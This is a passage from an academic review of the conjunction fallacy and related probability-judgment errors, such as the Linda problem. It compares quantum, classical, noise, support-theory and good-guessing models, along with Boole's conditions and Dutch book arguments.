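| Quantum model of 2011 | Settling one question changes the answer to the other, and people start with the likelier event | Order effects in surveys support the first part | Yes | Only by chance | The effect of question order is smaller than the fallacy |
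| Quantum sequential sampler | Interference, plus a random response process | Little for interference | Yes, but it favors conjunction fallacies | Only by chance | "A and B" has a higher average rating than both A and B |
| Classical model with disturbance | Settling one question changes the person's state of mind in some way | Order effects in surveys | Yes | No | No set of single fallacies could refute it |

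### Boole's conditions

Boole's "conditions of possible experience" test whether a set of ratings fits a single classical distribution. Boole's problem, as Abramsky explains in *Classical logic, classical probability, and quantum mechanics* (2020), is to work out what the logical relations between events imply about how often they can occur.

Filipp and Svozil report in *Boole-Bell-type inequalities in Mathematica* that three numbers between 0 and 1 can be the probabilities of A, B and "A and B" exactly when they obey the conjunction rule and the third is at least P(A) + P(B) − 1.

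The conditions amount to saying that no cell of the probability table is negative. *The Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen Argument and the Bell Inequalities* (2007) writes out the four cells. For Morier and Borgida's mean ratings of Linda (0.83 for "feminist", 0.26 for "bank teller" and 0.36 for both), they are:

- feminist and bank teller: 0.36
- feminist only: 0.83 − 0.36 = 0.47
- bank teller only: 0.26 − 0.36 = −0.10
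- neither: 1 − 0.83 − 0.26 + 0.36 = 0.27.

People who avoid the conjunction fallacy can still be incoherent, because they can rate the conjunction too low. If someone rated two events and their conjunction at random, they would commit the fallacy two-thirds of the time, rate the conjunction too low a sixth of the time, and be coherent only the remaining sixth of the time.

Abramsky derives such conditions from logic. If m statements can't all be true, at least one is false in every possible case, so their probabilities add up to at most m − 1. For example, "frost and a late train" and "no frost" can't both be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, which is the conjunction rule in another form. Abramsky and Lucien Hardy proved that a slightly more general version of this principle yields every condition of this kind.

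With more than two events, ratings can be coherent in every pair but incoherent as a set. Suppose someone gives each of three horses in a race a 0.5 chance of winning. Any two of these ratings are coherent, but the three add up to 1.5. Itamar Pitowsky proved that checking whether the ratings of many events and their pairs are coherent is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

*Is there anything non-classical?* stresses that Boole's inequalities apply only to probabilities under the same conditions. The −0.10 therefore shows that the Linda ratings don't describe one fixed distribution, but it doesn't show why.

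### Which ratings people give

Veloz and Sobetska think that psychologists have paid too little attention to this test. Most research asks why people break the conjunction rule, and assumes that they would obey it if they took the question literally. Veloz and Sobetska would first map which combinations of ratings people give, and then ask what constraints apply in place of Boole's. The 37 articles with full figures contained 416 combinations:

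| Ratings of A and B | Combinations | "A and B" above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both below 0.5 | 117 | 2 |
| One below 0.5 and one above | 194 | 51 |
| Both above 0.5 | 105 | 102 |

They conclude that experiments have explored only a narrow part of the possible range. Almost no events had ratings below 0.1, and double fallacies were rare except where A and B had similar ratings. They recommend looking for extreme double fallacies, such as ratings of 0.1 for each event and 0.5 for their conjunction. In their example, each event is improbable but the combination is a familiar love-story plot, in which two strangers' trains both fail and the strangers fall in love while they wait.

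Some of the gaps may be findings, though, because researchers choose the events but participants choose the rating for "A and B". When participants rated both events below 0.5, they almost always rated the conjunction below 0.5 too, which suggests that extreme double fallacies are rare. Veloz and Sobetska accept that they can't yet tell whether such cases are unexplored or just unlikely. They also suggest a link to synchronicity, Carl Jung and Wolfgang Pauli's idea of meaningful coincidence, but this gives researchers nothing definite to test.

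Some of the 416 combinations are also a problem for the noise model and the Bayesian sampler. Both models pull average ratings towards 0.5 but never past it, even if people handle compound events worse than simple ones. If "A and B" averages above 0.5, its underlying probability must be above 0.5. The probabilities of A and B must then be above 0.5 too, and so should their average ratings. But in 53 of the 416 combinations (13%), "A and B" averaged above 0.5 while A, B or both averaged below it. Some of these averages may be too close to 0.5 to matter, and some come from other scales, where the midpoint may not mean an even chance. An asymmetric prior could also allow the sampler to produce this pattern. The pattern is still worth checking against the original figures, because it tests the models without fitting any parameters.

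### A separate variable for each context

Dzhafarov and Kon's argument about the disjunction effect also applies to the conjunction and disjunction fallacies. They label each random variable (a quantity whose value depends on chance, such as a yes-or-no answer) with both its question and the context in which someone answers it, and argue that classical probability can then describe any data.

In the Linda problem, "teller" asked alone and "teller" considered as part of "feminist and teller" become two variables. Suppose the first has a 0.26 probability of "yes". The second shares a table with "feminist", where both are true with a probability of 0.36. The second variable must therefore have a probability of at least 0.36, say 0.40, so the conjunction rule holds in that table. No law of probability requires the two "teller" variables to have the same probability.

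Dzhafarov and Kon illustrate this view with three examples, including question order, and say they aren't defending it in full generality. But the method always works for a finite set of questions, because each context has its own table, which only has to match the answers people gave in that context.

We can still compare separate variables by calculating how closely they could agree if they shared a table. The probability of "teller" is 0.26 in one context and at least 0.36 in the other, so the two answers must differ in at least 10% of cases, which is exactly the size of the fallacy. Dzhafarov and Kon call a set of variables "contextual" only if the matching variables can't all agree as closely as each pair could on its own. The Linda variables never meet this definition, and neither do question-order effects that obey the QQ equality.

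The mathematician Andrei Khrennikov objected that many joint tables are usually possible and nothing determines which one is right, whereas a quantum model gives a unique answer. Dzhafarov and Kon reply that no table is the right one, because a joint table only describes how the variables could be related. The quantum model gets its unique answer from additional assumptions, which experiments can test. With classical probability, one can calculate the probability of rolling an even number from the probabilities of a die's faces, but one can't determine whether the die is fair without such assumptions.

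### Answers that change the state of mind

A single table makes the fallacy impossible, while a separate table for every context allows any result. Tull and Ozawa study models between these extremes. They represent a question as a process that takes a person's state of mind and produces an answer and a new state. Both classical and quantum models fit this description.

In what the paper calls a Bayesian model, answers may be partly random, but the state never changes. Deciding whether Linda is a feminist therefore does not affect the next answer, so the probability of "feminist, then teller" obeys the conjunction rule.

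If answers can change the state, a classical model needs only two states to produce the fallacy. Tull and Ozawa use probabilities of 0.024 for "teller" and 0.093 for the conjunction. Suppose a person starts in a "no" state, where the teller question gets a "yes" 2.4% of the time. The feminism question gets a "yes" 90% of the time and moves the person to a "yes" state, where the teller question gets a "yes" 10.35% of the time. The conjunction then has probability 0.90 × 0.1035 = 0.093. Like their three-state model, this one could fit data without the fallacy just as easily, for example if 10.35% were replaced with 1%.

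Ozawa and Khrennikov's classical model describes a 1997 Gallup poll that asked 1,002 Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest. Of those asked about Clinton first, 49% said "yes" to both questions, compared with 56% of those asked about Gore first. In the model, everyone starts with an answer ready for each question. After answering one, some people keep their other answer, some make it match the first, and some make it the opposite. With the right mix of people, the model fits the poll to within 0.75%.

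This model also obeys the QQ equality, which says that the probability of giving the same answer to both questions doesn't depend on their order. People who change their second answer to match the first always give the same answer to both, and those who change it to the opposite never do. Everyone else gives the same answer to both only if their prepared answers agreed. None of this depends on which question comes first, so a simple classical process can reproduce the quantum model's best-supported prediction. People in this model also repeat their earlier answer if someone asks a question again. Tull and Ozawa show that the usual quantum models can't combine this repetition with order effects.

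The model can also produce the conjunction fallacy. Suppose 3% of people are ready to say "yes" to both questions about Linda and never change their answers. Another 20% are ready to say "yes" to "feminist" and "no" to "teller", but change their second answer to match their first. If everyone else says "no" to "teller" in either order, 3% say "yes" to "teller" when it comes first, but 23% say "yes" to both questions when "feminist" comes first.

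No model of this type, classical or quantum, can produce a double fallacy without added noise. "Yes, then yes" can't be more common than "yes" to the first question, because a later question can't influence an earlier answer. Tull and Ozawa point out that this condition may fail if people know which questions are coming. People do know in the Linda problem, since they read the whole conjunction before judging it.

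Boyer-Kassem and colleagues' yes-or-no results count against this whole family, not just the quantum model, if silent and spoken answers follow the same rules.

### What could rule out classical models

To find data that no classical model of a specified type can fit, Tull and Ozawa suggest studying judgments people make side by side. In each trial, participants might watch a video and answer one of two questions about the sound (whether it is loud or whether it is far away) and one of two about the image (whether it is red or whether it is natural).

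The relevant test is a Bell inequality, which is one of Boole's conditions for four events. S1 and S2 are the answers about the sound, and I1 and I2 are the answers about the image. Four statements can't all be true together: S1 matches I1, S1 matches I2, S2 matches I1, and S2 differs from I2. By Abramsky's principle, their probabilities therefore add up to at most 3. In his example from quantum physics, they add up to 3.25.

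A total above 3 would rule out classical models in which the two judgments are separate processes, but only if the choice of question about the sound doesn't affect the answers about the image, and vice versa. Otherwise, ordinary influence between the judgments could explain the result. Tull and Ozawa say that earlier claims to have found such violations in psychology don't meet this requirement, and they expect it to be hard to meet.

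### From existence to prediction

Classical models of the usual fallacy data exist. Similarly, Nasu and Maruyama's theorem guarantees a classical model for almost any three rates in the disjunction effect. Researchers don't yet know which model, with its assumptions fixed in advance, can predict judgments it wasn't fitted to.

As a small test, we can treat Morier and Borgida's mean ratings as one person's and fit each model to the ratings for "feminist", "bank teller" and their conjunction. The table shows what each model then predicts for two other judgments.

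| Model | "Feminist or bank teller" | "Bank teller", just after deciding whether Linda is a feminist |
|---|---|---|
| Separate variable for every context | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Classical model with disturbance | 0.26 to 1 | 0.36 to 0.53 |
| Quantum model in a plane | 0.68 | 0.46 |
| Noise model or Bayesian sampler, with special treatment of compound events | 0.67 to 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Averaging, with the weights for "and" reversed for "or" | 0.73 | 0.26 |
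| Observed mean | 0.60 | – |

The first two models make such loose predictions for the disjunction that almost no rating could refute them. The quantum and noise models make nearly the same prediction, although they give completely different explanations. Both predictions are about 0.08 too high, but each mean is based on only 64 ratings, so chance could explain the gap.

The second judgment would distinguish the models much better. If deciding that Linda is a feminist changes how people think about her job, the rating for "bank teller" should rise from 0.26 to at least 0.36. The noise model, the original sampler and averaging predict no change. Boyer-Kassem and colleagues found little sign of such a rise in yes-or-no answers. Repeating their test with ratings would test the models on the kind of judgment in which the fallacy occurs.

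## What the results say about belief as a probability distribution

The idea that beliefs form a probability distribution can mean that people ought to have coherent degrees of belief, that they do have them but report them with error, or that a distribution is a useful summary of what they say and do. Different findings are relevant to each of these interpretations.

The fallacies can't refute the claim that people's beliefs ought to form a probability distribution, since people can break a rule they ought to follow. Whether people accept the rule is more relevant to that claim. Tversky and Kahneman report that people generally accept the conjunction rule in the abstract but violate it in concrete cases such as the Linda problem.

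We can test whether people have coherent beliefs beneath their reports by looking at what remains when random error averages out. The near-zero addition-law sums for Irish weather support the claim that they do, and average ratings that contain a fallacy count against it. We can test whether a probability distribution is a useful summary of people's beliefs by how well it predicts their answers. In the election study, the classical model predicted people's exact answers better than guessing did, though not precisely.

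### Prices that guarantee a loss

The best-known argument that beliefs should be coherent is about betting. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if a statement is true and nothing if it is false. Someone who gives the statement a probability of 0.26 should think 26 cents is a fair price for buying or selling the ticket.

Now take a person whose probabilities are Morier and Borgida's mean ratings, 0.26 for "bank teller" and 0.36 for "feminist bank teller". A bookmaker sells this person a ticket on "feminist bank teller" for 36 cents and buys a ticket on "bank teller" from them for 26 cents. The person is now 10 cents down and can't win the money back:

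| Linda is | The person collects | The person pays out | Result, including the 10 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A feminist bank teller | $1 | $1 | −$0.10 |
| A bank teller but not a feminist | $0 | $1 | −$1.10 |
| Not a bank teller | $0 | $0 | −$0.10 |

The disjunction fallacy also exposes people to a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees a loss. Someone who prices a ticket on "feminist" at 83 cents and a ticket on "feminist or bank teller" at 60 cents will buy the first, sell the second and lose at least 23 cents.

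According to the Dutch book theorem, which goes back to the statistician Bruno de Finetti, prices that obey the rules of probability never expose a person to a sure loss. Pothos, Waddup and colleagues (2021), in *What Is Rational and Irrational in Human Decision Making*, add that the argument works only for small stakes, because people who dislike risk may reasonably refuse a fair bet. A person can also avoid the loss by refusing to trade. But their prices would still be contradictory, because they value the "bank teller" ticket less than the other one even though it pays whenever the other does, and sometimes when the other doesn't.

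### Can quantum judgments escape the loss?

In *The rational status of quantum cognition*, Pothos, Busemeyer and colleagues (2017) argue that the two prices can be reasonable if "bank teller" on its own and "bank teller" considered together with "feminist" are different questions. They show that quantum probabilities meet each of the theorem's requirements, provided that every question is labelled with its context.

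With separate labels, the bookmaker can no longer be certain that the person will lose money. "Bank teller" might turn out false when someone checks it alone, while "feminist bank teller" turns out true. The person would then collect $1, pay out nothing and finish 90 cents ahead.

The person can avoid the loss only if the bets are settled by two separate verdicts on Linda's job, one reached in isolation and one reached after determining whether she is a feminist. If a single check settles both bets, the table above applies and the person loses.

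Pothos and colleagues give the example of a baby called Eve, who sleeps on her front 90% of the time. Her parents bet on her position at 10 p.m. and 11 p.m., but checking on her wakes her up, and she moves around before going back to sleep. If nobody checks at ten, the probability that she is on her back at eleven is 0.10. Suppose that a check leaves her on her back half the time. The probability that the parents find her on her front at ten and on her back at eleven is then 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45. Judging the conjunction more probable isn't a fallacy here, but the two bets can't be on the same night, because one requires the parents to check at ten and the other requires them not to.

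In another example, a boy overhears his parents wondering whether "Bubbles" will have a heart attack and assumes they mean his pet fish. If they also mention a trip to the supermarket, he realizes they mean his grandfather, who has the same nickname. He can reasonably think his grandfather is more likely to go to the supermarket and have a heart attack than his fish is to have a heart attack. But "Bubbles will have a heart attack" refers to a different event in each case, and a bookmaker would have to say which one the ticket covers.

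Linda's job differs from both cases. The psychologist Steven Sloman objected that the world contains "the equivalent of a registry for people", which can settle whether she is a bank teller regardless of what else anyone asks. Pothos and colleagues accept this and class the Linda judgment as an error, because people treat questions as dependent on context when they aren't. The 2021 paper also calls it irrational. In *Perspectives on correctness in probabilistic inference from psychology* (2019), Pothos, Basieva and colleagues are more lenient about Linda. They suggest that after the feminism question, people may judge whether bank teller is a typical job for feminists. They still count the judgment about Scandinavians' hair and eyes as a fallacy.

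The proposal also allows for a judge who settles bets in the same context-dependent way as the bettor. Sharing that method would protect the bettor from the judge, but not from a bookmaker who insists on using the registry.

Even in theory, the protection covers only some sets of bets. In the earlier example, the quantum model gave "feminist, then bank teller" a probability of 0.27, "not a feminist, then bank teller" 0.12 and "bank teller" alone 0.03. A person who trades at these prices can buy the first two tickets for 39 cents and sell the third for 3 cents. If one check of Linda's job settles all three bets, the payouts cancel and the person loses 36 cents, the size of the interference term. Pothos and colleagues acknowledge that someone using quantum probabilities is safe only if they decline to bet on certain combinations of events. They think declining is sensible when measuring one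 thing disturbs another.

Almost any pair of prices would be consistent if we gave the two versions of a question separate labels, as Dzhafarov and Kon do with their context-labelled variables. Pothos and colleagues agree that classical probability can do this too, but argue that quantum theory at least restricts how far the two versions can differ. That restriction is an advantage for the quantum model as a description, but it doesn't make the prices rational. As the 2021 paper points out, following a set of rules consistently isn't enough to be rational, because someone could also consistently say "yes" to everything.

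The 2017 paper also tests whether context changes the question people take themselves to be answering. Its 1,838 participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda, Bill or a new character called Julie fitted various descriptions. Some judged "bank teller" on a separate screen, while others judged it on the same screen as "feminist" and the conjunction. Typical estimates, converted back from the paper's logarithmic scale, were about 9 on the separate screen and 11 on the shared one. For Bill playing jazz, they were about 5 and 7. Both differences were statistically significant but small.

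Pothos and colleagues infer from the higher estimates that the question's meaning had changed, so people who commit the fallacy are rational given how they understand it. However, the neighboring sliders could have raised the estimates without changing how anyone understood the question. They also assume that "bank teller" on the shared screen is already being judged in the context of feminism. On that assumption, anyone who rated the conjunction above the "bank teller" beside it broke the conjunction rule within a single context. The same seems to apply to the two-option Linda problem.

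### The fallacy as good guessing

Some philosophers defend the answer without changing the question about Linda's job. In *Good Guesses*, Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) consider guesses about which of four law schools Latif will choose, where the probabilities are 38% for Yale, 30% for Harvard, 20% for Stanford and 12% for NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess, and "not Yale" is a strange one, although it is more likely to be true. They conclude that a good guess balances accuracy against informativeness.

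In their model, a false answer is worth nothing, and a true answer that rules out a share q of the possibilities is worth J^q. The number J measures how much the guesser cares about being informative. The expected value of a guess is

P(answer) × J^q.

Linda could be a feminist or not and a bank teller or not, which makes four possibilities. With J = 4, a probability of 0.80 for "feminist" and an independent probability of 0.10 for "bank teller", the values are:

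| Answer | Probability | Share of possibilities ruled out | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminist | 0.80 | 1/2 | 1.60 |
| Feminist or bank teller | 0.82 | 1/4 | 1.16 |
| Feminist and bank teller | 0.08 | 3/4 | 0.23 |
| Bank teller | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.20 |

The ranking contains both fallacies, although the probabilities are coherent. "Feminist and bank teller" ranks above "bank teller" whenever J exceeds 2.44, while "Yale" ranks above "Yale or Harvard" only when J exceeds 10.25. Committing the conjunction fallacy therefore requires much less concern for being informative than making an ordinary guess about Latif.

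The model predicts more fallacies as the added detail becomes more probable given the other part. Dorst and Mandelkern cite an experiment in which Tentori and Crupi asked about Mark, a scientist who held between 0 and 100 of the 100 tickets in a lottery. The more tickets Mark had, the more people ranked "scientist and will win the lottery" above "scientist". The model also explains double fallacies, such as those about the runner Peter, because each part of that conjunction is probable given the other. It doesn't need a character sketch to predict fallacies, and in a 1986 study by Yates and Carlson, 56% of people committed the fallacy when judging the chances of a state tax rise and an Oscar for Bo Derek.

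Tversky and Kahneman considered a similar idea but thought people were unlikely to read a request for probabilities as a request for informative answers. Dorst and Mandelkern reply that people weigh accuracy against informativeness whenever they form opinions or talk, and that "What's most likely?" is a normal way to ask for a guess. But they admit that people also bet on conjunctions, a mistake their account explains but doesn't excuse, and they conclude that people are bad at conscious reasoning about probability.

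The model also has difficulty explaining numerical answers. The expected values in the table give a ranking, but they aren't probabilities (the first two are above 1), so the model needs another step to explain why people rate the conjunction at 0.36. It predicts that the error will shrink or disappear when people estimate frequencies, because "10 women" is as informative as "20 women". But in the replication by Chandrashekar and colleagues, the error was still large when separate groups estimated frequencies.

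Other researchers accept that guesses involve a tradeoff but dispute the formula. Skipper argues in *Good Guesses as Accuracy-Specificity Tradeoffs* that the formula violates some plausible constraints on good guesses, and proposes an alternative. In a test described in *Experimenting With Guesses* (Quillien 2025), people guessed the color of a ball drawn from a box and could name as many colors as they liked. The formula fitted fairly well, except for a box with five balls of one color, three each of two others and one of a fourth. It predicted that most people would name two colors for that box, but most named one or three. Quillien and colleagues think that a guess conveys a rough picture of the whole distribution and that naming only one of two equally common colors would distort that picture.

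Linnemann and Azhar (2024), in *Better permissible guesses*, point out that on Dorst and Mandelkern's account, the permissible guesses depend on how one weighs accuracy against specificity. This makes J adjustable, but researchers could estimate each person's J from problems like Latif's and then predict who will commit the conjunction fallacy.

### Why looser theories of belief don't help

Dorst and Mandelkern assume that a probability distribution underlies people's guesses. The alternatives to probability that Tversky and Kahneman list, including belief functions, upper and lower probabilities and possibility theory, have looser rules for belief but still include the conjunction rule. In all of them, an event is a set of possibilities, and a set never scores lower than one of its subsets.

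Upper and lower probabilities describe the beliefs of someone who can't settle on one probability table. Suppose a commuter considers several tables, in which the probability of frost ranges from 0.10 (its lower probability) to 0.30 (its upper probability). In every table, "frost and a late train" is at most as probable as frost, so neither its lower nor its upper probability can exceed the corresponding one for frost.

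A belief function measures how much of the evidence implies an event, and any evidence that implies "frost and a late train" also implies frost. In possibility theory, an event is as possible as its most possible outcome, so removing outcomes from an event can't make it more possible.

These theories do relax binary complementarity. The commuter's upper probabilities are 0.30 for frost and 0.90 for no frost, which add up to 1.20. Upper probabilities could therefore describe the 120% totals in the election study, but not the conjunction and disjunction fallacies in the same data.

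### Judging descriptions instead of events

A theory that allows the fallacies has to let two descriptions of the same event receive different probabilities. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed such a theory in *Support Theory* (1994), in which each description has a degree of support that reflects how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of a description is its support divided by the combined support for that description and its alternative.

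In Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 paper, one group estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. Another group estimated the probability of a California earthquake causing such a flood, and its average estimate was higher.

Suppose "a massive flood" has a support of 2 and "no massive flood" has 98, so the judged probability of a flood is 2 / (2 + 98) = 2%. Unpacking the description into "a massive flood caused by a California earthquake or by anything else" leaves the event unchanged but brings a vivid possibility to mind. If the earthquake flood has a support of 3 and other floods have 2, the judged probability becomes 5 / (5 + 98) = 4.9%.

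The theory requires the parts to have at least as much support together as the whole does when its parts aren't listed. A single part can still have more support than the whole, as the earthquake flood does here, so the theory allows the conjunction fallacy. It also allows people to rank Brazil above "South American country". It is less helpful with explicit disjunctions such as "Switzerland or Austria", where it sums the support for the two countries. Adding "or Austria" should therefore normally raise the judgment. Carlson and Yates found that people often ranked an "or" statement below one of its parts, but this doesn't test the rule directly, because the two events in each statement could happen together.

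The experiments in *Support Theory* confirmed that unpacking a description raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. The effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, which fits the finding that counting people reduces conjunction errors. The noise model also predicts that separate judgments of several parts will sum to more than a judgment of the whole. But it predicts the same average judgment for two descriptions of the same event, unless people misread one more often, so unpacking within a single question is the better test.

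Support theory implies that judgments of an event and its negation add up to 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues report totals above and below 100% and extend the theory to allow for them. The totals in the election study may raise the same problem.

### Stored beliefs and constructed ones

The statistician Dennis Lindley said that "inside every incoherent person there is a coherent one trying to get out". On this view, people have a stored probability distribution and read their answers from it with some error. Alternatively, they may construct an opinion when asked, from whatever the question brings to mind.

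Tversky and Kahneman compare judging probabilities to looking at a landscape. Someone who estimates the angles and distances between three landmarks may judge the angle at A larger than the angle at B, yet judge the side opposite A shorter than the side opposite B, which is impossible in a triangle. Similarly, people sometimes judge A more probable than B, but A given B less probable than B given A. This violates the rules of probability, because both conditional probabilities have P(A and B) as their numerator. The viewer may have only separate impressions of each angle and distance, rather than a faulty map.

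The noise model and the Bayesian sampler fall between these views. In both models, people construct each answer by counting remembered or imagined cases, but they draw the cases from the same source for every question. That source implies a distribution even if nobody has calculated it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the question changes which cases people draw on.

Some evidence suggests that answering one question can change the response to a later one. In the health survey, asking about age first roughly halved the errors. Pothos and colleagues also describe an experiment by Townsend and colleagues in which people saw a face and chose whether to attack or withdraw. People attacked 69% of the time, but only 59% when they first had to say whether the face was good or bad. However, this experiment measured a choice of action, not a probability judgment.

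Repeating a question doesn't by itself show whether people store a belief or construct an answer each time. Toubia and colleagues' participants gave almost the same average ratings of Linda three weeks later, which would happen if they had stored their beliefs or if they had constructed their answers in the same way both times.

A better experiment would be to ask the same people for the same probabilities many times, far enough apart that they forget their answers, and average each person's answers. The experimenter could then add a related question or unpack one of the descriptions for half of the participants. If people store a probability distribution, the averages should show no lasting change, but if they construct their opinions when asked, the averages should shift.

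Dorst and Mandelkern's defence is compatible with constructed opinions. They suggest that people have too little computing power to hold probabilities for everything, and may form them only for the possibilities that a question raises. These probabilities could be coherent within one question but not across several.

### What a distribution can summarize

A probability distribution can usefully summarize a person's beliefs if the errors are small, even if the person doesn't store one. Its main use is to predict how the person would answer questions they weren't asked. Tversky and Kahneman warn that incoherence limits this use, because a person's rating for "A and B" doesn't even give a safe lower bound for their rating of A. They add that people who break the conjunction rule can't be expected to follow more complicated principles that depend on it, such as Bayesian updating.

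The size of the errors matters too. In the word problem, the estimate for words ending in "ing" was about three times the estimate for words with "n" in sixth place, so making them consistent requires a correction of at least a factor of three. If people think only half of the words with "n" in sixth place end in "ing", the factor rises to six. The numbers don't show which estimate to change. For the Irish weather events, by contrast, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) gave a good estimate of the average answer for "A or B".
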